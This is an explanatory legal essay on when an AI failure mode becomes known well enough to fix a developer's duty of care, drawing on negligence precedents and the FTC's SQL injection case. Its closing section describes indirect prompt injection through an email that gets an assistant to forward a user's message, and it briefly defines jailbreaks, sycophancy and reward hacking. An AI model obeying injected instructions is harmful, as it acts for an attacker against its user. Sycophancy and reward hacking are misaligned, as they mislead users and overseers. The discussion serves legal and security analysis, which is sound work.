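# When an AI failure mode becomes known well enough to set a standard of care

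## Why a duty of care needs a date

Under the civil law of negligence, a person or firm must pay for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. When someone sues the developer of an AI system for negligence, the court must decide what the developer should have known and done on the day it released the system. The date matters because researchers and users discover the ways AI systems fail one at a time, often after release, and a precaution that every competent engineer takes this year may have been unknown two years ago. A court that judged an old release by present knowledge would be blaming the developer for not predicting later research. It would also be a mistake to accept ignorance as a defense from a firm that never looked for problems.

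Suits of this kind are already in the courts. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation acting for the plaintiffs, announced three new cases in San Francisco against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. The claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death (Gibson, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

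### What a plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers usually divide negligence into four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind for which courts award compensation. California judges give jurors a shorter version, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), which requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

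Duty and damage seldom depend on dates. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that American tort law already places a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, including AI developers. Damage normally means bodily injury or harm to property, and Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

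Knowledge matters most to breach and causation. Causation has a factual part, which is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and a legal part called proximate cause, which excludes harm too remote or too unforeseeable to blame on the defendant. Harm is foreseeable here if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, even without predicting the exact sequence of events. Scholars disagree about how broadly to describe the harm, and *Acting with AI* (2026) takes up that dispute.

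When a malicious user causes harm, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that public warnings from AI experts and the companies themselves weaken that defence. They also describe foreseeability as a flexible concept, because judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the related defence that a user who tricks a model past its safeguards has broken the chain of causation, and would allow it only for sophisticated tricks. That limit also needs a date, because a trick that took ingenuity to discover may be widely known a year later.

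### Actual and constructive knowledge

A failure mode is a way an AI system repeatedly goes wrong, as distinct from a single incident. A developer has actual knowledge of a failure mode when its own people have seen it or read about it. Internal test results and emails can prove this. A developer has constructive knowledge when it should have known about the failure mode, whether or not it did. To prove that, a plaintiff needs evidence of what researchers had published and what competent engineers generally knew.

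In Choi's account, the standard is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert must both know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, including commonly used techniques. But a reasonable modeler does not have to build in cutting-edge research, especially if it has yet to take hold in practice. The date of knowledge, from which courts treat a reasonable developer as knowing of a failure mode, falls somewhere between the publication of research and its common use. That gap can last several years, and most of the argument in a lawsuit would be about where in it a given release fell.

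Expertise makes the date earlier. *Operational Agency* (2026) restates a general rule of tort law that someone with superior skill or knowledge must exercise a matching level of care. A developer that finds a failure in its own laboratory before anyone else has written about it therefore cannot use its competitors' ignorance as a defense. Constructive knowledge sets the latest date for all developers, but a firm's actual knowledge can make its own date earlier.

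Awkwardly, a firm that tests thoroughly learns of failures first and so becomes answerable first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes a way round this by comparing developers to fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. It argues that developers have a duty to find out about harms, including those visible only when they monitor use in aggregate, and that failing to find out is itself the violation. They need only look as far as is reasonable. A developer may legitimately limit what it can see to protect users' privacy, but one that chooses a design to avoid knowing about harms is evading the duty. This is a proposal, not settled law, and Choi reports doubts about whether fiduciary duties can work for companies that answer to both users and shareholders. Even without the fiduciary analogy, it seems right that deliberate ignorance should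 not delay the date from which a developer is answerable.

### The Hand test

Knowing of a danger does not settle what to do about it. The best-known test for that comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Two tugs close by had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak: her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, reduced the question to three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

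B < P × L.

Hand stressed that the likelihood of a breakaway varied with place and time, and was higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. Because barges in this harbour were constantly on the move in wartime, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore part of the loss.

Reasonable estimates of P also change over time. Suppose a developer can add a $200 safeguard that would prevent a $1 million accident. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of the accident at one in a million, the expected loss is $1, and the developer can leave out the safeguard without being negligent. Then researchers show that the chance is really one in a thousand. The expected loss is now $1,000, five times the price of the safeguard, so leaving it out is negligent, even though only the knowledge has changed. The break-even probability is B divided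 by L, or one in 5,000, so the date of knowledge in this example is the day a reasonable developer's estimate passes that figure.

The burden can change as well. If the only known safeguard had cost $5,000, the duty would not have required it even at a chance of one in a thousand, and would have begun when somebody found the $200 version. The duty can also require an imperfect safeguard, since one that stops half the accidents saves an expected $500, well above its $200 price.

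No court will have figures this clean for a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence. The formula is useful here because it separates when the risk looked serious enough from when the remedy became cheap enough, and a plaintiff has to date both.

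### When a whole industry is behind

Developers will often answer that they did what everyone else was doing. A trade's customary practice is evidence of reasonable care, and Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic authority on the limits of that evidence. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale further north and lost a barge each. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds that evening, but neither tug received it because their only radio sets were the masters' private ones, which did not work. Four other tows had sheltered at the Breakwater after the milder morning forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had received a report like the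 evening one.

Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. He did not need such a broad rule to decide the case. By his own account, there was no settled custom about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and he was willing to say that the operators who thought them necessary were right.

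Sailors had known about gales for centuries, but radio was new, so the date that mattered was when radio became available as a precaution. Hand's opinion is less precise about that date than its reputation suggests. He wrote in July 1932, four years after the barges sank, that an adequate radio set "can now be got at small cost", but he did not say what one cost in March 1928. Prices and techniques change much faster in AI than they did in marine radio, so a court dealing with AI would need to be stricter about which year's evidence it used.

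Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by customary care rather than Hand's rule, so they are at fault only if they depart from an established practice of their profession. Choi thinks customary care arguably suits AI better, because methods are still changing quickly and differ between applications. He adds that experts would have to testify openly about what the custom is, and that obviously unacceptable practices would still bring liability. But the choice of standard greatly affects when a precaution becomes required. Under customary care, that happens once practitioners have adopted it. Only a handful of firms build the most capable models, so they could delay that date by all waiting to adopt the precaution.

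A legislature can set the date more precisely. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025) sets four conditions: the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation caused death or injury; the rule was meant to prevent that kind of occurrence; and the victim belonged to the class of people the rule protects. Jurors must then find negligence unless the defendant has an excuse. Obeying the law does not prove that a defendant took enough care, and an agency cannot create a duty of care unless the legislature has delegated that power to it.

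According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, though voluntary standards carry less weight. A standard helps only if it is specific. Choi criticises the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology because it lists broad principles and leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

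### Product liability and consumer protection

Plaintiffs rarely rely on negligence alone. Megan Garcia pleaded negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices when she sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a federal judge let the case proceed (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025).

Most product liability now relies in practice on ideas of reasonableness close to those of negligence, Choi observes, although it is known for being strict, meaning that the maker pays whether or not it was careless. In a typical American design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker failed to give a reasonable warning. Both depend on what the maker could have foreseen when it sold the product.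 Some states also let a jury find a design defective because it was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and the maker's knowledge matters less under that test. European law instead gives producers a development risk defence if they could not have discovered the defect.

US law has not settled whether an AI system is a "product". In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical product. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims about the design of an algorithm to go forward.

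Consumer-protection law is mostly about what a firm told its customers. Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a misleading claim can be unlawful even if the firm believed it, so the date when the firm learned of a failure is less often decisive. That date still matters if the firm kept advertising the system as reliable afterward, because the plaintiff can argue that the firm's silence about the failure misled people.

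### From first report to expected mitigation

All these doctrines call for evidence about when people learned things. For a failure mode in AI, that history divides into five stages.

1. First report: someone describes the failure, whether in a paper, a blog post or a complaint.
2. Replication: other people confirm it, ideally on other systems.
3. Accepted knowledge: specialists treat the failure mode as established and stop disputing that it exists.
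4. Available precaution: a measure exists that lowers the risk, and a developer could adopt it at bearable cost.
5. Expected mitigation: leaving the precaution out counts against a developer in court, before a regulator or among its peers.

A first report gives actual knowledge to those who read it but does little to establish constructive knowledge, since many first reports turn out to be wrong or peculiar to one system. The case for constructive knowledge grows as others replicate the finding and is strong once specialists agree. A precaution may become available before or after that agreement. Sailors accepted the danger of gales long before tugs could carry radios, and engineers sometimes have a cheap precaution before their field agrees that it needs one. Unlike the other stages, expected mitigation depends on a judgment by courts, regulators or peers about what developers ought to do.

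Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face between acting early, which may produce useless rules, and waiting while serious harm occurs. A court faces the same problem in retrospect when it must decide how much evidence should have been enough.

Five failure modes have enough history to test the stages on. Prompt injection is an attack in which a system follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data, such as a sentence hidden in a web page. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to provide what its developer trained it to refuse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Reward hacking is earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. A fabricated answer, often called a hallucination, is false content stated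 as fact, such as an invented court case.

Official vocabulary is a poor guide to how well known each failure mode has become. The glossary that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 has entries for hallucination, jailbreaking and sycophancy, but none for prompt injection or reward hacking. Its closest term to reward hacking is "goal misspecification", meaning an objective that imperfectly captures what the developer wanted.

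## How knowledge was dated for hospital ampoules, asbestos, factory noise and SQL injection

Judges and regulators were setting dates of knowledge for hazards long before anyone sued over a chatbot. The best-known cases include those about disinfectant in hospital ampoules, asbestos dust, factory noise and SQL injection attacks on shopping websites. In the noise litigation, judges who had read the same documents chose dates more than ten years apart.

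### Hospital ampoules

In October 1947 two men had minor operations on the same day at the Chesterfield and North Derbyshire Royal Hospital. Dr Graham, a visiting anaesthetist, gave each of them a spinal injection of nupercaine, and the injections left both men paralysed from the waist down. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether Graham or the nursing staff had been negligent.

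The nupercaine came in sealed glass ampoules. Their outsides were not sterile, so a needle that brushed against one could carry an infection into the patient's spine. To prevent this, Graham's senior colleague Dr Pooler began soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and Graham copied him. Graham knew that phenol would be very dangerous if it leaked into an ampoule through a crack, so he inspected each ampoule before using it. He did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see or feel. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into both ampoules through such cracks.

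Expert witnesses for the defence testified that competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally appreciate the risk. The defence also relied on the medical literature. British anaesthetists first read about the risk in 1951, in Professor Macintosh's textbook on spinal anaesthesia. The judges therefore found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles."

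Denning also said that a hospital could not complain of being found negligent if it kept soaking its ampoules after the 1951 warning. Nobody was suing over a later injury, so the remark did not affect the outcome, but it shows that a senior judge was ready to date a duty from one authoritative textbook. He added that the accident to these two men had first revealed the danger. The first victims of a new hazard will often lose for this reason, and Denning openly accepted that. He feared that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients' good.

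In 1947 some hospitals already dyed their phenol so deeply that any leak would show, and defence counsel conceded that a deep dye would probably have exposed the contamination. This precaution would have taken almost no effort. Lord Justice Somervell said that Graham would only have had to speak a sentence to a nurse. Under the Hand test, the burden was close to zero and the loss was enormous, but a competent anaesthetist of 1947 would have seen no real probability of a leak from an ampoule he had just inspected.

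The firm that made nupercaine used deep dyes, and analytical chemists knew the method. Graham had never heard of it, and the only British paper on soaking ampoules that anyone could trace did not mention it. The Court of Appeal judged him by what anaesthetists knew, not chemists.

The outcome also depended on how the judges described the danger. Graham said in evidence that he knew in 1947 that phenol might leak through a crack. But the judges defined the danger more narrowly, as a leak through a crack nobody could detect, and no ordinary anaesthetist knew of that. A court faces a similar choice when a developer knew of a general weakness in its model but not of the particular trick that exploited it.

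### Asbestos

Graham was one doctor following a senior colleague. American courts expect more of a company that has been selling the same product for decades.

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when he was disabled by asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing asbestos dust. Borel testified that at the end of the day he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew it was bad for him, but the insulators told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before the trial. A jury found the manufacturers liable and put the damages at $79,436.24.

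The manufacturers appealed. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, and that Borel must have contracted such a slow disease well before then. In the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law rejected that date. Judge Wisdom's opinion went through the medical record:

- In 1924 a doctor named Cooke described asbestosis in an English worker who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos textiles.
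- In 1927 an American worker made the first official compensation claim associated with asbestos.
- By 1934 American doctors were reporting cases among insulation workers, and by the middle of the decade the medical profession accepted the hazard universally.
- In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in asbestos textile factories and urged precautions.
- In 1947 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a quasi-official body, began recommending limits on exposure to the dust.

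The testimony also made it very hard to defend 1968 as the date of knowledge. One expert said that doctors had published "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects before 1935. The manufacturers' own expert, Dr Clark Cooper, agreed that the danger had been common knowledge in the 1930s, and added that limiting exposure could control it.

The manufacturers did have one helpful study, in which Fleischer, Drinker and their colleagues examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards in 1945, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But the survey was poor evidence of safety, because 95% of the people examined had been in the trade for less than ten years and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. The researchers themselves had cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and they recommended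 ventilation and respirators. When Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers for a study published in 1965, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and abnormalities in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. A developer who points to a reassuring test of an AI system should likewise expect to be asked whether the test could have found the harm if it was there.

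The Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must keep up with scientific research, and the law presumes that it knows what the research contains. It must also test its own product in proportion to the danger, and may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None of these manufacturers had ever tested what their products did to insulation workers, or checked whether the workers' exposure exceeded the recommended limits.

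The duty to test can move the date of knowledge earlier than any publication, because it makes a manufacturer answerable for what reasonable tests would have revealed. The duty would probably not have helped the two men in Chesterfield. Investigators later tried to crack ampoules in the same way, and according to Denning nobody could reproduce the invisible crack.

Borel complained that the manufacturers had not warned him, and a manufacturer can give a warning as soon as it knows of a danger. The judges held that the duty to warn began once the danger was foreseeable. Even a remote danger can call for a warning if it is grave enough, and here the judges relied on an earlier decision that the maker of a polio vaccine had to disclose a one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from it. A developer could therefore owe its users a warning about a failure that it does not yet know how to fix.

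But *Borel* fixed no exact year. The appeals judges asked only whether the jury had enough evidence to find that the danger was foreseeable when the manufacturers sold the products. "At least as early as the 1930s" was precise enough, since Borel had breathed the dust from 1936 onwards and each exposure could have added to the damage. The jury found that two of the manufacturers had not been negligent in failing to warn of a foreseeable danger, yet held the same two strictly liable for failing to warn of it. The judges called this puzzling but let it stand, because the law does not require juries to be consistent.

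Later courts have continued to treat the question as open. In a suit over an insulator named Russel Migues, the Fifth Circuit refused to read *Borel* as establishing that every asbestos product is unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law. In England, half a century after *Borel*, the trial judges in the two cases that reached the Court of Appeal as *White & Ors v SSHSC and Cuthbert v Taylor Woodrow* (2024) were still reviewing the old literature to establish what people had known about asbestos and when.

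### Factory noise and the 1963 booklet

People have known for well over a century that prolonged loud noise causes deafness. Manufacturers had developed ear protectors by the early twentieth century, and some members of the armed forces wore them in both world wars. But employers and workers long regarded deafness as an unavoidable part of noisy work. The hazard and a precaution had both been known for decades before a court expected employers to act.

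The leading case on when that changed is *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), a group of claims by shipyard fitters and labourers in north-east England, some of whom had started work in the 1930s. Mr Justice Mustill put the employers' date of "guilty knowledge" at 1963, according to the legal website legalguide.ie. Much of the men's hearing loss had happened before then, and he compensated each man only for the loss that came later. When an injury builds up slowly, the date of knowledge therefore determines both whether the defendant pays and how much of the injury the defendant pays for.

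In 1963 the Ministry of Labour published a booklet, *Noise and the Worker*, following a report by a government committee under the scientist Sir Alan Wilson. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) sets out the committee's findings. The booklet told employers to survey their noise and get specialist advice. If the noise exceeded a rough threshold of 85 decibels in any of the main speech frequencies for eight hours a day, they should start a programme to reduce it or protect hearing. Where they could not make the workplace quiet enough, they should provide ear defenders. Wilson's committee thought scientists knew too little to justify legislation, but it called voluntary action "possible and, indeed, essential". General regulations on noise took effect only in 1990, so the shipyards' duty under the law of negligence began about 26 years before a statutory one.

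Mustill's reasoning helps explain why a government booklet could count for more than earlier medical papers. He warned against judging employers by documents that lawyers have selected for trial, because each was once part of a "flood of print" that no employer could read in full. An employer could miss an article in a medical journal much more easily than a ministry booklet written for employers. Mustill also thought that employers are not liable for a risk while their industry regards it as inescapable, but that better knowledge, better technology or a change in social attitudes can later require them to guard against it. He wrote that an employer has to keep up to date, but that a court should be slow to blame him for "not ploughing a lone furrow". He gave more weight to common practice than Hand had in *The T.J. Hooper*, though he agreed that it is not decisive.

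A publication does not fix the date of knowledge for every employer. Tony Walton, a solicitor, describes a later deafness case in which the judge heard expert evidence and put the defendant's date at 1972 instead of 1963. *VWF*, by the law firm Thompsons, reports a case about car fitters whose vibrating tools had injured their hands. The trial judge relied on a technical document from 1975, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding and settled on 1989. Nobody had shown that the employer knew of the document or why it should have known, for example by proving that the leading trade journals had published it. It was not enough that many leading car manufacturers had helped produce it. A plaintiff who relies on an AI research paper could also have to prove that it reached people like the defendant, although *Borel* suggests that a manufacturer would find it harder than an employer to argue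 that it had not.

### Knitting factories and greater knowledge

After 1963 the argument moved to lower levels of noise. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, on a scale adjusted to the sensitivity of the human ear. Each extra three decibels doubles the sound energy. The code warned that the limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people are much more susceptible than others. In 1976 a British Standard gave employers a way to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at lower levels.

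Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 or 86 decibels. The trial judge found that the noise had slightly damaged her hearing and valued the injury at £5,000. Her case and several others became test cases for employers across the local knitting industry who had kept within the 90-decibel limit.

All sides accepted the test that Mr Justice Swanwick set out in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* in 1968. An employer may follow a recognised practice that has long been used without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. While knowledge of a risk is still growing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date with it and act on it without undue delay. An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. Swanwick told courts to weigh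 the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions, much as Hand had.

The trial judge, Judge Inglis, accepted that the code had made the risk below 90 decibels foreseeable. He asked when a reasonable employer should have stopped regarding that risk as acceptable. For an employer with average knowledge, he chose the time when a 1987 government consultation paper made the terms of a new European directive on noise generally known. He then allowed two years to introduce hearing protection, so liability began in about January 1990.

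Judge Inglis set an earlier date for two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, because he found that both understood the risk well enough by the beginning of 1983. He allowed them the same two years to act, so they became liable from the beginning of 1985. Courtaulds had set up a noise committee, and in 1983 its legal department and medical officer circulated a memorandum recommending hearing protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. It had also opposed an earlier draft of the European directive because of cost, but had not argued that such noise was harmless. A Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 included a table showing the risk of hearing damage after 40 years' exposure as zero at 80 decibels, 10% at 85 and 21% at 90.

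Quantum, the company answerable for Mrs Baker's employers, and Guy Warwick, a small firm, both stayed in the average group. One of Quantum's managers had known about the European proposal since 1982, but nobody there had considered the level of risk below 90 decibels. As far as the evidence showed, nobody at Guy Warwick had ever heard of the 1972 code.

The Court of Appeal then moved the dates earlier. It allowed employers only six to nine months to introduce protection and treated Quantum as one of the better-informed companies. The UK Supreme Court restored Judge Inglis's dates by three votes to two.

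| | Employers with average knowledge | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | About January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Supreme Court dissent, 2011 | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

These are the dates from which each court would have held the employers liable for negligence. The two-year allowance accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. After deciding when a developer should have known of a failure, a court still has to decide how long the developer had to fix it, and for software that might be days or months.

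The majority disagreed about when a company's greater knowledge should bring an earlier date. Judge Inglis had admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments and medical officers to be worse off than companies "who wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought the test made this inevitable. Lord Mance disagreed, because he thought an earlier date was fair when extra resources or diligence produced fresh knowledge, and Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had learned nothing that was not already published. They had only formed a different opinion about what to do, and the judge had in effect blamed them for acting alone but not going far enough. Lord Dyson replied that appreciating that a limit is no longer acceptable is enough to make a company liable. Lord Mance had no majority for his view and accepted the 1985 date. The rule that greater knowledge brings an earlier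 date therefore survived, but Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, gave it only lukewarm support, and its best authority is still the 1968 test.

Lord Mance's distinction would be useful for AI companies. A laboratory that discovers a new failure in its own tests can fairly be held to an earlier date. If it has only read the same papers as everyone else and is the first to decide that the risk is too high, it has a better claim to be held to the same date as the others. Under Lord Dyson's approach, it would be held to an earlier date in both cases, and a memorandum recommending a safeguard would be strong evidence against the company that wrote it, which might discourage people from writing one. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, called the decision unsatisfactory in some crucial areas, and not only from a claimant's point of view.

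Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented and would have held all the employers liable from the late 1970s. Lord Kerr argued that an employer who relied on the code as a defence also had to accept its warning that some workers would not be safe. The minister who introduced the code had called it "a blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr answered that it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". From 1976 employers could work out how many of their workers were at risk, and Judge Inglis had found that cost was never a valid reason for not offering ear protectors below 90 decibels. Lord Kerr was particularly critical of an engineer who had testified for Courtaulds. The engineer agreed that his advice to industry in those years had been about how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm.

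Lord Saville thought the dissenters relied significantly on hindsight. Lord Mance answered more specifically that the statistics showed no obvious noise level at which employers could stop taking precautions. For a 60-year-old exposed to the noise for 40 years, the tables put the added risk of a given hearing loss at about 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. Somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and an expert committee had done so. That is a good reason to let employers rely on an official limit, but a less convincing one for not handing out ear protectors, which cost little at any of those noise levels.

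Following an official code is not always a defence. Lord Dyson said it might fail if, for example, lobbying by interested parties had lowered the standard, apathy and fatalism had prevailed among everyone concerned, or the code had fallen behind the science. The lobbying example would matter wherever AI developers help to write the standards by which courts later judge them. The knitting companies also had an exact number to comply with. Most AI guidance gives developers no such number, so they would find the same defence harder to use.

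### SQL injection and paragraph 10

The fashion company Guess began selling clothes on its website in June 1998. Like other online shops, it kept customers' details in a database that the website could search with commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form or a browser's address bar, and a badly built site passes them on to the database, which runs them. In February 2002 a visitor used this method to read customers' credit card numbers. (Prompt injection takes its name from the attack, but programmers can reliably separate SQL commands from data, whereas a language model reads both as the same kind of text.)

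In its 2003 complaint *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc., and Guess.com, Inc.*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Guess.com had been open to "commonly known or reasonably foreseeable attacks", including SQL injection, since at least October 2000. In paragraph 10, the FTC asserted that the information technology industry commonly knew of the risk and of simple, publicly available ways to prevent it. It said that security experts had been warning the industry since at least 1997, that at least one security organisation had released free protective measures in 1998, and that the industry began to receive reports of successful attacks in 2000.

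By the day of the breach, the warnings were about five years old, the free defences about four and the first reports of attacks about two. In the stages of the previous section, 1997 is the first report and 1998 the available precaution. The reports of 2000 are a kind of confirmation, since they proved that the attacks worked outside the laboratory. Under the Hand test, free defences reduce the burden to the work of installing them, and reports of real attacks raise the estimated probability of a breach. A lawyer suing an AI developer could copy the structure of this compact argument.

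Guess could have found weaknesses in the FTC's account. The FTC did not name the experts or the security organisation. Its dates refer to attacks on web applications in general, so Guess could have argued that SQL injection became well known later, just as Graham's judges distinguished invisible cracks from cracks in general. One organisation's release of free defences does not prove that an ordinary clothing retailer had heard of them, and an English court rejected a similar inference in the case about vibrating tools. The account's first sentence has the same flaw as Hand's remark about the price of radios, because in 2003 the FTC wrote that the risk "is" commonly known, when the question was what the industry had known by February 2002. The three dates largely correct that flaw. The FTC never explained why it chose October 2000 as the start of the vulnerable period, though it said reports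 of successful attacks began that year.

Guess settled, so no court ruled on any of this, including paragraph 10. The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the agreement. When the FTC announced the settlement, it noted that a consent agreement is not an admission that the company broke the law.

The case also differed from a negligence case in its legal basis, because the FTC accused Guess of misleading its customers. First, the company had told them that it kept their information encrypted at all times, which was untrue whatever Guess knew about SQL injection. Second, it had led them to believe that it took reasonable and appropriate measures to protect the information. Paragraph 10 matters to the second accusation because the FTC had to explain why a site without these defences was not reasonably protected.

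The settlement required Guess to look for new risks itself. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the company had to set up a security programme, test its safeguards regularly and adjust them based on the results. An independent professional had to assess the programme within a year and every two years after that, and the order was to last twenty years. These terms resemble the duty in *Borel* to test a product and keep up with research, but here a regulator wrote the duty down in advance for one company.

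The FTC used this wording again in a newer complaint against the operators of another computer network, which Nolan (2009) quoted in *Deja Vu*, a post on a site for security professionals. The FTC again alleged a failure to assess whether the system was vulnerable to "commonly known or reasonably foreseeable attacks", and gave SQL injection as the example. It also accused the operators of leaving out defences that were "simple, free or low-cost, and readily available". The 2003 complaint had called the defences simple and publicly available, so the newer wording put more stress on their low cost. By 2009 the FTC had less need of a history like the one in paragraph 10, because its public complaint against Guess was nearly six years old and anyone responsible for a shopping website could have read it.

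DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* reviewed the cases that the FTC brought over weak security under its general consumer-protection power between 2002 and 2024. Except in three cases about specific false claims, every complaint used the word "reasonable" about security practices. Together, the complaints form an informal standard for what the FTC considers inadequate security. Twenty of them, filed between 2005 and 2024, objected to companies storing personal information unencrypted. But most of the FTC's cases ended in settlements, and a long run of allegations is weaker evidence of a legal duty than a few contested judgments would be.

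One company, LabMD, did fight its case, and in 2018 a federal appeals court found the FTC's order against it too vague to enforce. DFRLab found that the FTC's later orders were more specific and more closely tailored to the failures behind each complaint. A regulator can allege in general terms that a company missed "reasonably foreseeable" attacks, but it has to specify in its order what the company must do.

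## Prompt injection: a well-known attack without a complete cure

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email, and one email contains an instruction to forward her latest message to another address. The sender has no access to her account and no authority over the assistant, but the assistant may still forward the message because it reads every email and can send them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text reaches the system through something it retrieves rather than through the user.

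AI companies have known about prompt injection since 2022 but still cannot fully prevent it. When the FTC accused Guess of failing to protect against SQL injection, it could point to simple, widely available defences. A plaintiff suing over prompt injection would have to explain what a careful developer does about a danger it cannot remove.

### Why the database defence does not carry over

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. For the email assistant, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails. Developers can label these parts and train the model to give some of them priority, but this only makes the model more likely to follow that priority and does not guarantee it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David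 C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

Databases do have such a boundary. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command in advance with a blank in it, and the program sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. If the visitor types a database command where a name should go, the database treats it as a name, searches for a customer called that, and finds nobody. The defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also stops new ones.

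Developers usually defend against prompt injection by scanning incoming text for suspicious instructions, training the model to ignore them, or marking which passages are data. These defences make an attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### From a private email to common knowledge

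The AI safety startup Preamble made the first report privately. According to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was then selling to software developers. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May.

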